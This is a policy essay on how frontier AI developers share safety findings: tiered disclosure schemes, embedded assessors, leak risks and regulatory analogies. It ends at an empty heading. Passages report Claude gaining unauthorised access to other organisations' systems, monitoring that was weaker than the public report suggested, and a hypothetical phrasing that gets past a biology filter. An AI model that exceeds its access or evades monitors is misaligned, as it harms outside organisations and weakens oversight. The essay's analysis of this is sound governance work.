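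Rivals should be reassured by a disclosure only as far as the evidence supports it. In the simulated races that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, players often deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down. Real companies can also send mixed signals without deceiving anyone. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, because about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements may describe different periods or different kinds of work. A competitor reassured by the October report would want one of Amodei's embedded evaluators to check whether that explains the difference.

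## Proposals to divide disclosure between regulators and the public

A developer reveals less that attackers could use if it shares its most sensitive findings only with officials and experts it trusts. This can also keep the findings from rivals, provided that none of them belong to the trusted group. Companies and researchers have proposed several versions of this arrangement, which differ in who belongs to the group and how long the findings should stay secret.

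### Three tiers for biology tests

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out the industry's own scheme. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and covers tests of whether a model could help someone create or use a biological threat.

| Tier | Who may see the information | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
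| Public | Anyone | The research question, field of biology, type of test, participants, models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings, full results on public benchmarks, and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, important suppliers | Complete threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and the techniques testers used to improve the model's performance |
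| Private | The developer and others responsible for controlling the risk, sometimes including government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, details of training data, and private test sets |

The Forum wants information to reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it won't create an information or attention hazard. The American state laws instead make publication the default and require the developer to justify each redaction.

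In the public tier, a report on a benchmark should still include one sample question, with hazardous details such as virus names removed. A study with human participants should give their scores for comparison. Reports should also state the general level of risk with and without safeguards. Most of the developers that Bowen and colleagues surveyed in early 2025 published less than this.

The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether developers should publish the techniques testers use to improve a model's performance, such as extra tools or further training. Many favored publication because readers can't judge a reassuring result without knowing how hard the testers tried. Others feared that publication would help people misuse models. The Forum kept the techniques in the trusted tier, but suggested that a developer might publish the number of hours its testers spent or the general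 approach they took.

The trusted tier does little to prevent race effects because it includes other AI developers. A competitor could read a detailed interpretation of a model's results that journalists and most academics would never see. Developers may need this access to improve their own tests, but anyone who defends the scheme as a way to slow the race would have to explain why it gives competitors the results.

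### When the result decides the tier

The Forum lists 18 types of information and says the right tier for eight of them may depend on what the test finds. Some experts want developers to be more open about everything when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general facts, such as the overall level of risk.

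The scheme therefore calls for more openness about reassuring results than about alarming ones. This is a sensible way to protect against attackers, who usually learn little from a test in which a model fails to show a dangerous capability. Outsiders also need the evidence from such tests to catch false reassurance. But the scheme gives outsiders the most evidence about the models that worry them least. Once a developer has admitted that a model is dangerous, outsiders mainly need to know whether the safeguards are good enough, and the scheme keeps specific weaknesses in the private tier.

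Missing detail can also reveal a test result. Suppose one model in five crosses a threshold, and developers publish unusually brief reports on 90% of those models and 10% of the rest. A reader who sees a brief report can infer a 69% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. The inference adds nothing if the report states the level of risk, but the same reasoning applies to smaller omissions. The Forum lets testers withhold the exact branch of biology if the results make naming it sensitive. If a company has always named the branch before, an attacker may guess why it has stopped. The company could prevent this by deciding what to publish before it runs the test, though it would then sometimes withhold harmless facts or publish facts it would rather withhold.

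The guidance is also inconsistent about naming models. One passage favours naming a model that is already publicly available, even if this adds to the hazard, because outside security experts can then help. Another tells developers not to publish which model they tested if the results reveal a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A developer that finds such a weakness in a publicly available model could cite either passage.

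The scheme came out of the Forum's expert discussions and reflects preliminary thinking across the member companies that would apply it. These companies know best what their tests contain, but they also benefit from a wide private tier, and the Forum would keep training data there partly to protect proprietary information. No outsider decides whether a result is alarming enough to move an item to another tier, and the scheme has no appeals procedure.

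### A ladder with dates and appeals

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, the July 2026 paper that proposed a signed justification for every restriction, also sets out four levels of disclosure:

- Level 0 is full publication of the code, data, testing procedure and overall results.
- Level 1 is publication with prompts, model weights or attack details removed, and the reason recorded.
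- Level 2 gives sensitive material to vetted outsiders, who try to reproduce the result or break the safeguard.
- Level 3 announces now that the material exists and why it is being held back, and releases it once the risk has fallen or defences are in place.

Every restriction under the ladder needs a date or condition for reconsidering it, and unlike the Forum's scheme, the ladder has no level for permanent secrets. A public log records the type of material withheld, the level, the review date and the names of the committee members who approved the restriction. Anyone may challenge the decision, and a new committee must then review it, with at least half its members new to the case.

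The committee must normally include an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. A company may use its own safety team instead of the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary, but it must still name an external reviewer if it claims a method reduces catastrophic risk. In the closest real example, METR (2026) checked Anthropic's redactions against the full text.

The paper compares its approach to the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and side effects. The comparison works well for a new training method that supposedly makes models safer, but less well for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the best evidence that a model can explain how to make a pathogen is a transcript of the model doing so.

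Nobody appears to have tried the ladder on a frontier developer's disclosures. The paper reports a trial of its scoring system on eight research papers. The trial shows that people can apply the scores fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that a committee would make good decisions about what to keep secret. Large developers might also have dozens of restrictions to review at every release, and would be tempted to approve them in bulk.

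### Internal models and compute figures

Charnock and colleagues listed questions for developers about models they use internally for sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data. The questions cover capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, including how long a model works without human direction, whether testers have tried to fool its monitors, and which uses the company forbids. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

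One question is what share of the computing power a company uses to run models internally goes to this sensitive work. Overseers could take a sharp rise as a sign that the company is automating its research. Charnock and colleagues worry that competitors would see the same figure and feel compelled to speed up their own automation. They suggest publishing a normalised or high-level figure. Where that isn't possible, or would still intensify racing, developers could give the data to regulators or to outsiders under confidentiality agreements.

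Normalising the figure may not help much. If the share rose from 30% to 45%, an index starting at 100 would hide both percentages but rise to 150, and the rise is what might alarm a rival. Reporting only that the share lies between 25% and 50% would hide the change from rivals, but also from overseers. Hiding it would also be a drawback if developers are trying to pace one another, because under the pacing model rivals can hold back only if they see each other's progress soon enough.

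Charnock and colleagues would put four disclosures first: how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. Compute shares are not among them. Most of this information concerns how careful a company is, so competitors would learn relatively little from it about how fast the company is progressing.

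Disclosing how careful developers are can also have a race effect. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer might point to a competitor's weaker governance to argue that its own is good enough. They expect such problems to be manageable or small in practice, partly because OpenAI already publishes some of its monitoring and escalation procedures, but they have no measurements. Showing governance details only to regulators would prevent developers from making this argument, but it would also prevent customers from rewarding the more careful company.

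*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the chance that an AI capability leads to harm. Participants supported sharing general insights widely but reserving detailed scenarios and numerical estimates for trusted technical bodies. Some suggested basing each recipient's level of access on its security clearance or legal mandate. This would give governments more say over who is trusted than the Forum's scheme does, which leaves much of that choice to the companies.

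The participants thought that the structure of a risk estimate might often be more useful to share than its numbers, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. Defenders need the structure because it shows where they could interrupt an attack. But an attacker may gain more from a diagram that identifies the hardest step than from an estimate that the step succeeds 30% of the time. The Forum keeps complete threat models out of the public tier for similar reasons.

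Participants also proposed legal protection for people who disclose a risk in good faith before anyone has a remedy. Without that protection, a developer might avoid telling even a regulator about a problem it can't yet fix.

### Delay as an alternative to permanent secrecy

All three disclosure schemes allow a developer to delay publishing some information. The Forum would let details of a specific weakness reach a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tell regulators immediately which internal models are related to which public ones, and tell the public after a short delay.

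Delaying publication works best for information that would help rivals. If a competitor is three months behind and a developer publishes a figure six months late, the competitor has probably already passed the point that the figure describes. Overseers can still use the figure to check what the developer said at the time. Late figures are much less useful for enforcing agreements on the pace of development, because a developer that breaks one could keep its lead for the whole delay.

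If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, a developer that withheld results about its model's hacking capabilities for 12 months would publish them five or six months after anyone could download an equally capable model. By then, attackers would learn little from the results, but defenders would get the warning too late.

If a developer must publish details of a weakness on a set date, attackers could exploit it before it is fixed, as can happen when a software company misses the deadline for fixing a flaw. But a developer that promises to publish only after a fix may never have to publish. As a compromise, the developer could announce on the set date that the weakness remains, and withhold the method for exploiting it until a fix exists. Outsiders could then ask why the fix is taking so long.

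A developer can also prove that it hasn't altered a passage during the delay by publishing a cryptographic hash of the passage on the day it withholds it, as Anthropic did for the software flaws that Mythos Preview found. The hash would not prove that the original passage was accurate or complete.

### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders can't easily verify a written report, public or confidential, without access to the company's systems. Embedded assessors have that access and can publish their conclusions while leaving most of the sensitive evidence inside the company.

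*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out options for such an arrangement. Assessors could test monitoring systems directly, interview staff and read internal records. They could work for a fixed period, until they finish an agreed set of tests, or permanently. The developer could require them to use company laptops and restrict what they copy or take away. These restrictions reduce the risk of theft but can weaken the assessors' independence if the company controls their notes.

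Public disclosure of an assessment could range from nothing, to the fact that it took place, to a summary or detailed report of its findings. An exit clause could let the developer block publication of the findings, as long as the public still learned the assessment's purpose and dates. This might persuade a hesitant company to take part. But companies would use the clause mainly when the findings were bad, so readers might reasonably treat an announcement without findings as a warning.

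The paper rejects that level of control for regular use. It recommends permanent assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, while the assessors would control the rest of the text and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

It also recommends a process for escalating serious problems that the company has not resolved. Assessors would first go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and finally to a government agency, which could receive a largely unredacted report. An alarming result would therefore lead to more disclosure, but only to officials, and the government would not need to store detailed files on every developer in case one proved dangerous.

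Other industries have long used resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. These inspectors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas an AI company's assessors are there because the company invited them.

### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI agreed

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company can't publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic may require them to redact certain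 sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

A broad enough right to redact can be almost as strong as a veto. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment of AI-assisted research that METR published on 5 November. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material, so readers know the extent of the redactions.

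Even a national legislature may be outside the trusted group. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the basis for those redactions, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report. White cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

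On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay allows time to fix a weakness, but it can also push publication past a model's release, when the findings would have mattered most to customers.

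Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Readers can then tell whether the assessors found no problem in a system or were never allowed to examine it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

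In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than he had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He agreed, however, that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

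Gyges (2026) is more hostile to the idea. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before METR's staff moved in, Gyges argued that METR has too few people, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself discloses the social ties and the fact that it shares a building with some AI company staff. A law could fix the lack of authority by giving assessors a right of access, as Illinois will do for its compliance auditors from 2028, but it could not quickly produce experts with no connection to the industry.

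### One finding, several audiences

A hypothetical case shows how the tiers would work together. On 1 March 2027, a company finds that its new model, tested without safeguards, has crossed the company's threshold for helping beginners with dangerous virology. On 8 March, its testers find a way of phrasing questions that gets past the model's biology filter. The company puts the model on sale on 1 May and finishes repairing the filter on 1 July.

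The table combines the Forum's tiers with embedded assessment and the legal deadlines.

| Audience | What it would receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessor | Everything, including the phrasing, but only on the company's premises | From 1 March |
| Government testing institute | The results and the phrasing, so that it can test the repair | Within days of 8 March, if the company chooses |
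| Other developers | A warning that this type of weakness exists, without the model's name or the phrasing | Mid-March |
| Health agencies and companies that make DNA to order | The kind of laboratory work the model helps with | Before 1 May |
| State regulators | A summary of risks from the model's internal use | The next quarterly filing |
| EU AI Office | A report on the model and its evaluations | About 1 May |
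| The public | The fact that the model crossed the threshold, the type of test, and a note justifying any redactions | By 1 May |
| The public | The type of weakness, the dates of discovery and repair, and who tested the repair | After 1 July |

The state regulators might never learn of the weakness. It is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has suffered harm and the model has not deceived its developer. The quarterly summaries they receive cover risks from the company's own use of the model, but this weakness matters mainly when customers use it. The company could report the finding to the state through a confidential channel, but no rule clearly requires it to.

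The public report due on 1 May creates the hardest problem. The Forum wants developers to state the level of risk with safeguards in place. If the company truthfully reported that this risk is still high, attackers would learn that someone can beat the safeguards. But the Forum also wants developers to withhold findings that point to an exploitable weakness until they have fixed it. The company can't claim that the safeguards work, because California bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It could omit the rating and describe the redaction in general terms, but a careful attacker might guess the reason.

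The company could avoid this conflict by delaying the sale for 61 days, until it has repaired the filter. It could then publish an honest rating that would help attackers very little. The company needs secrecy in May because it decided to sell the model then, so an overseer who sees the redaction should ask about that decision first.

If the repair never succeeded, the Forum's suggested time limit would let the company share the method more widely on 8 March 2028, even if the method still worked. Under the ladder, a committee would have set a review date at the start and recorded the restriction in a public log. An entry in March 2027 would have let journalists ask about the restriction before the sale, but it would also have given attackers an early hint.

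### Whether confidential files stay secret

Tiered disclosure protects the public only if the people who receive confidential files can keep them secret. The chance of a leak rises with each extra copy and each extra month a copy is kept.

In January 2024 an intruder broke into a US government system that held comparable files. Chemical plants had used the system, an online tool run by the cybersecurity agency CISA, to submit lists of dangerous chemicals, assessments of their own vulnerabilities and security plans. The intruder got in through a remote-access device between 23 and 26 January, days after CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same product. CISA told the companies in June that it had found no evidence of stolen data but could not rule out unauthorised access. It had encrypted the files and said the intruder's type of access would not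 have revealed the keys.

Congress had let the legal authority for the chemical security programme expire in July 2023, so for six months CISA had kept sensitive files for a programme it could no longer enforce. The case shows that even a specialist security agency can let an intruder into such a system, and can keep files after the reason for collecting them has gone. It doesn't show that confidential filing always fails, since the encryption may well have worked.

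A similar collection is now growing in Europe. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

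In October 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, dozens of security specialists criticised this duty in an open letter. They warned that many government agencies would have a continually updated list of unrepaired flaws, which would tempt both thieves and the agencies' own intelligence services. They also feared that companies would rush to file reports instead of working on repairs. The final law lets the national team that receives a report delay sharing it for security reasons.

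Every flaw that the Act covers is already known to at least one attacker, so a leak would help only other attackers, which weakens the objection. The objection is stronger for AI filings about weaknesses that the developer found in its own tests, because attackers could first learn of them from a stolen report.

The recipient may also use the information for its own purposes. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report security flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. A 2023 report from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, described how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including one connected to the Ministry of State Security, which conducts foreign espionage. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule probably contributed to a rise in Chinese state groups' use of previously unknown flaws. The timing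 is consistent with this, but neither Microsoft nor the Atlantic Council could trace an attack to a particular company's filing.

Democratic governments also have intelligence services, and the Forum's private tier may include national security agencies. An agency that wants to use a model for hacking could be interested in a way around the model's cyber safeguards. Developers that operate in several countries might also face demands for the same file from rival governments.

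Private evaluators are targets too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems for openings. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Developers, who hold the original files, have also had leaks. A regulator's copy therefore adds to an existing risk, and adds most when one office holds files from every company.

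### Holding less detail and inspecting on site

Regulators can reduce the damage from a theft of their records by collecting less information. An official deciding whether to investigate needs to know that a safeguard has failed, how often and since when, but seldom needs the exact wording of the prompt that got past it. California already requires only a short, plain description in incident reports. The EU requires fuller filings, which are a more tempting target for theft, particularly by rivals.

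Officials who hold only summaries depend on the company to write them fairly. They can check the summaries by reading the full records at the company's offices, which keeps sensitive material off the government's network. The Illinois law lets developers require their auditors to read records this way. However, a company might change or delete a record before the next visit. A regulator could detect changes by keeping a hash of each file, and could guard against deletion by requiring the company to keep the originals. The states already require companies to keep the unredacted versions of redacted documents for five years.

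Inspection also takes skilled people. A state office with a few generalists could store a thousand pages of evaluation results, but its staff might not know what to ask a company's engineers. Governments could hire specialists or rely on embedded assessors, whose access still depends on what each company agrees to. In an emergency, such as a model spreading across other organisations' servers, officials would need technical details too urgently to wait for a visit.

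Some of the remaining risk comes from keeping files too long. The phrasing in the invented case is dangerous until 1 July and much less so afterwards, if the repair works. If an agency deleted its copy then, a theft in August would expose little. Chemical plants can't change their location or layout so easily, which is one reason CISA's old files remained sensitive.

Governments could also promise by law not to use reported weaknesses for espionage, as the critics of the Cyber Resilience Act asked, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether an intelligence service kept that promise. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants also raised the possibility of a trusted body outside government and industry that would collect reports and share the lessons. They cited the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for American aviation, which was created because companies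 were reluctant to give data directly to regulators. For AI, such a body would keep raw reports away from intelligence agencies, but it would need security as good as theirs because it would hold every company's secrets in one place.

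## What confidential tiers cost outside scrutiny

Under every tiered scheme, somebody sees the full record, but the developer or the government chooses who. Outside scrutiny is checking by people neither of them chose, such as an academic who examines a benchmark for flaws or a reporter who follows a tip. METR's staff at Anthropic don't count as outside scrutiny, however critical they are, because the company invited them.

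### What outsiders do with a safety report

Outside reviewers can catch some errors in a confidential report. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that a model then in use was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. They also thought the survey was too small and too poorly framed to show much. They still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

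Preparing for a reviewer can also expose mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case from seven months earlier.

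A few invited reviewers will miss mistakes that a crowd would catch. If each reader independently had a 5% chance of noticing a particular mistake, three readers would catch it 14% of the time and 100 would catch it 99% of the time. Real readers often overlook the same things, so the crowd's actual advantage is smaller. But outsiders may also look for different mistakes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that scientists outside the companies would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than employees do from faster development. Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, wants the evidence published partly so that outsiders can tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones.

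Public disclosures also let outsiders compare developers. A regulator or assessor can do some of this in private, and METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. But customers and job applicants can't act on a comparison they never see, and they need details of the test as well as the scores. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87% may not mean its model is better. Readers can't calculate that interval if the developer withholds the number of questions.

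Competitors read these documents for safety methods too. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who study other companies' system cards and risk reports to learn how those companies handle problems such as monitoring. Companies have tried sharing such evidence privately, but she says this is very difficult in practice. If she is right, redactions meant to keep rivals from speeding up may also make it harder for them to improve their safety.

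Voters and most legislators have only what is public or what a company chooses to tell them. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents in which Claude had broken into other systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". A member of Congress who had only the letter could not have judged whether the misconfiguration fully explained the incidents. Anthropic later walked the letter back, according to a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better, and wrote that the public benefits from having people whose job is to scrutinise frontier developers.

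Outsiders also check the regulator, but they cannot use a confidential filing to do so. If a state office receives a worrying summary and does nothing, the public sees the same thing it would have seen if there had been nothing to worry about.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models up to mid-July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk that a model trusted with important work will act against the people it works for, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a long appendix on how the company monitors its own use of the models and that monitoring's limitations.

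Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess, published on 20 October, was that the risk had indeed been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

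Someone who had read only the public version would therefore have had about the right idea of the level of risk, but too much faith in the monitoring. That matters most for the next model, because limited capability stops being reassuring as soon as a model becomes more capable, while good monitoring might keep working for some time. A reader who thought the "low" rating rested largely on monitoring would have expected it to last longer than METR's reasons justify.

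Withholding the examples may have been justified. If they showed what a monitor had missed, an attacker or a misaligned model could have used them. The reviewers still conveyed the main point by saying in which direction the hidden evidence had changed their assessment. The public now knows that the published account of the monitoring was too favourable, but not by how much.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, but the public learned about the monitoring because the company allowed it.

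The public and internal versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording. In the public version, Anthropic described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the internal version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and then wrote that it "seems plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close to 2 the estimate was.

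METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's fuller assessment of research speed, published the same day, shows what readers lose when they get a verdict without the evidence. Brinsa reports that METR estimated a twofold acceleration but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3-fold or threefold. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Independent review matters more for such evidence than for a clear-cut result, because another competent analyst might well reach a different answer.

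### Device malfunctions in a closed database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unintentionally tested, on a large scale, what happens when a regulator has data that the public doesn't. Hospitals, researchers and lawyers look up problems with medical devices in its public database, MAUDE. From the late 1990s, the agency also let some manufacturers report well-known types of malfunction and injury in periodic summaries, which went into a separate database that the public could not search. Manufacturers still had to report deaths individually.

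In March 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that the closed database had received at least 1.1 million reports since 2016. For surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue inside the body, the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, less than 1% of the total, while the closed one contained nearly 10,000. One surgeon had searched the public database after a stapler locked up during an operation and found nothing. He then surveyed other surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

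The FDA warned doctors about surgical staplers the day after the article appeared. That May, after adding the summary reports, it counted about 110,000 stapler incidents since 2011, including 412 deaths. It closed the programme and in June released about 5.7 million old reports. In 2021 it moved staplers for internal use into a stricter regulatory class.

Outsiders could no longer see that surgical staplers, a common instrument, failed often. Hiding the failures had no security benefit, and nobody had claimed that it did. The purpose was to save paperwork on problems that the FDA considered well understood, so the case can't show that secrecy is wrong for biological or cyber risks. It is good evidence, though, that a specialist regulator can hold the relevant numbers for years without acting on them as it does once they are public. The FDA has since accepted summary reports into the public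 database, so saving paperwork did not require secrecy.

### Worst-case chemical accidents

American chemical safety law is a closer comparison, because officials did weigh terrorism against accident prevention. In 1999, the Clean Air Act required about 15,000 plants to file plans that included a worst-case accident, how far a toxic cloud could travel, and how many people lived within that distance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) intended to put all of this online, but the FBI and other security agencies objected that a searchable national list would show attackers which plants could kill the most people. This risk is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

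In August 1999, Congress exempted the worst-case data from freedom of information requests for a year while the government studied the question. The Justice Department concluded that the danger of a terrorist attack on a chemical plant was real and credible, and predicted that posting the data online would increase it. The EPA predicted that publication would probably reduce accidents significantly, because plants would face pressure to use safer chemicals or store smaller amounts.

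The resulting rule, issued in August 2000, put paper copies in at least 50 government reading rooms. Visitors had to show identification and could take notes but not photocopies. They could look up ten plants a month, plus any plant whose worst accident could reach their home or workplace.

Local residents who could get to a reading room lost fairly little, but anyone comparing plants across the country lost a great deal. At ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000 files, and a team of 50 would need two and a half years.

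The limits hinder some attackers much more than others. They would greatly slow a group searching for the country's deadliest plant. But a group that had already chosen a city could read about every major plant there in one or two visits, though its members would have to give their names. It could also find large chemical tanks by driving around. The restrictions certainly hurt researchers and only plausibly improved security. No known attack on an American plant has drawn on these files, before or after the restrictions, so we can't tell from the record whether the country became safer.

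One advantage of reading rooms over the AI schemes is that nobody chooses the readers, so the scrutiny still comes from outside. Reading rooms for AI safety reports would work best for material that is dangerous or commercially valuable in bulk, such as long tables of results. They would not protect a phrase that defeats a filter, because a visitor could remember it.

### When the embarrassed party decides what is hazardous

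Developers decide what to cut from their own public documents, and even honest ones can cut too much. An impartial judge would withhold a passage if it was likely to do the public more harm than good, but a developer also considers harm to itself. Suppose a passage would do two units of harm by helping attackers, five units of good by exposing a flaw that outsiders could help fix, and four units of harm to the company through embarrassment and lost sales. The judge would publish it, but the company would count six units of harm against five of good and cut it. The company could truthfully give public safety as the reason, since the passage is somewhat hazardous.

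When a hazardous result is also impressive, the bias reverses and favours publication. If a passage would do five units of harm and two of good but bring the company four units of favourable attention, the company would publish it even though the judge would withhold it. Self-redaction can therefore show the public too many striking capability results and too few weaknesses.

When a company cites race effects as a reason for secrecy, it is especially hard for outsiders to separate that reason from self-interest. A company may have reasons unrelated to profit for withholding information that would help attackers. But if it published information that helped rivals catch up, it would also lose its lead, so the public-spirited and commercial reasons for secrecy apply to the same passages. Anthropic gave both reasons for the November redactions.

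### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | What outsiders gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A stated reason for each redaction | A pattern to question, such as many cuts for commercial reasons | The company writes the reasons |
| An independent reviewer of redactions | A second opinion from someone who has read the full text | Depends on who appoints the reviewer |
| Expiry dates | The full text eventually | Often too late to affect a release |
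| Public aggregate figures | Trends and totals at once | Hard to keep anonymous, and easy to misread |

Requiring stated reasons for redactions, as the American state laws already do, is the easiest remedy but the weakest on its own, because readers can't tell whether a reason is accurate or just convenient. Even an honest description may be hard to write. METR had trouble clearly describing some of the November redactions without revealing what it had agreed to withhold, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

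An independent reviewer can address that problem. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what was withheld from the public. In its four-company pilot, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. In November, by contrast, it warned readers that most of the key evidence was missing. Such statements take only a sentence or two, give attackers no information, and help readers decide how far to trust a document.

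Government classification provides some evidence that a reviewer with real authority changes decisions. Since 1996, a US interagency appeals panel has heard requests to release documents that one agency wants to keep classified. In its first two decades or so, it released additional material from about two-thirds of the documents it ruled on. People appeal the decisions that look weakest, so agencies were certainly wrong less often than that overall. But trained officials had judged these passages too dangerous to release, and colleagues from other agencies with the same clearances disagreed.

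No reviewer of AI redactions has comparable power. METR can report that a redaction mattered but can't reverse it. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and its law already lets auditors read the full text, so the state could partly address this by asking them for an opinion on each redaction. But developers will hire their own auditors, so a reviewer appointed by the state would be more convincing.

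Expiry dates suit information that becomes less dangerous with time, and they keep secrecy from continuing just because nobody has thought to end it. The FDA's closed database grew for about 20 years. If each report had become public after two years, surgeons would have seen the stapler figures long before 2019. But expiry dates don't help someone deciding today whether to use a new model.

Aggregate figures can inform legislators' debates without identifying a target. In 2003, Congress's General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) used the restricted chemical data to report that a worst-case release at any of 123 plants could threaten more than a million people. This is harder with frontier AI because so few companies develop it. If a state reports three incidents in a year, and one involved an AI agent breaking into a foreign government's website, people will probably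 know which developer was involved.

Publishing only the number of incidents can also penalise a company for searching thoroughly. Anthropic extended its search for unauthorised access from 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. It found no further incident as serious as the first four, but a company that searches so widely will generally find more incidents than a company that hardly looks. Regulators should therefore publish the amount searched next to the number of incidents.

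If a law could add only one of the four, the most helpful would probably be an independent reviewer required to say whether the missing passages would change a reader's conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues did roughly this for the monitoring examples, correcting a false impression without exposing anything dangerous.

### Whether people report more when findings stay private

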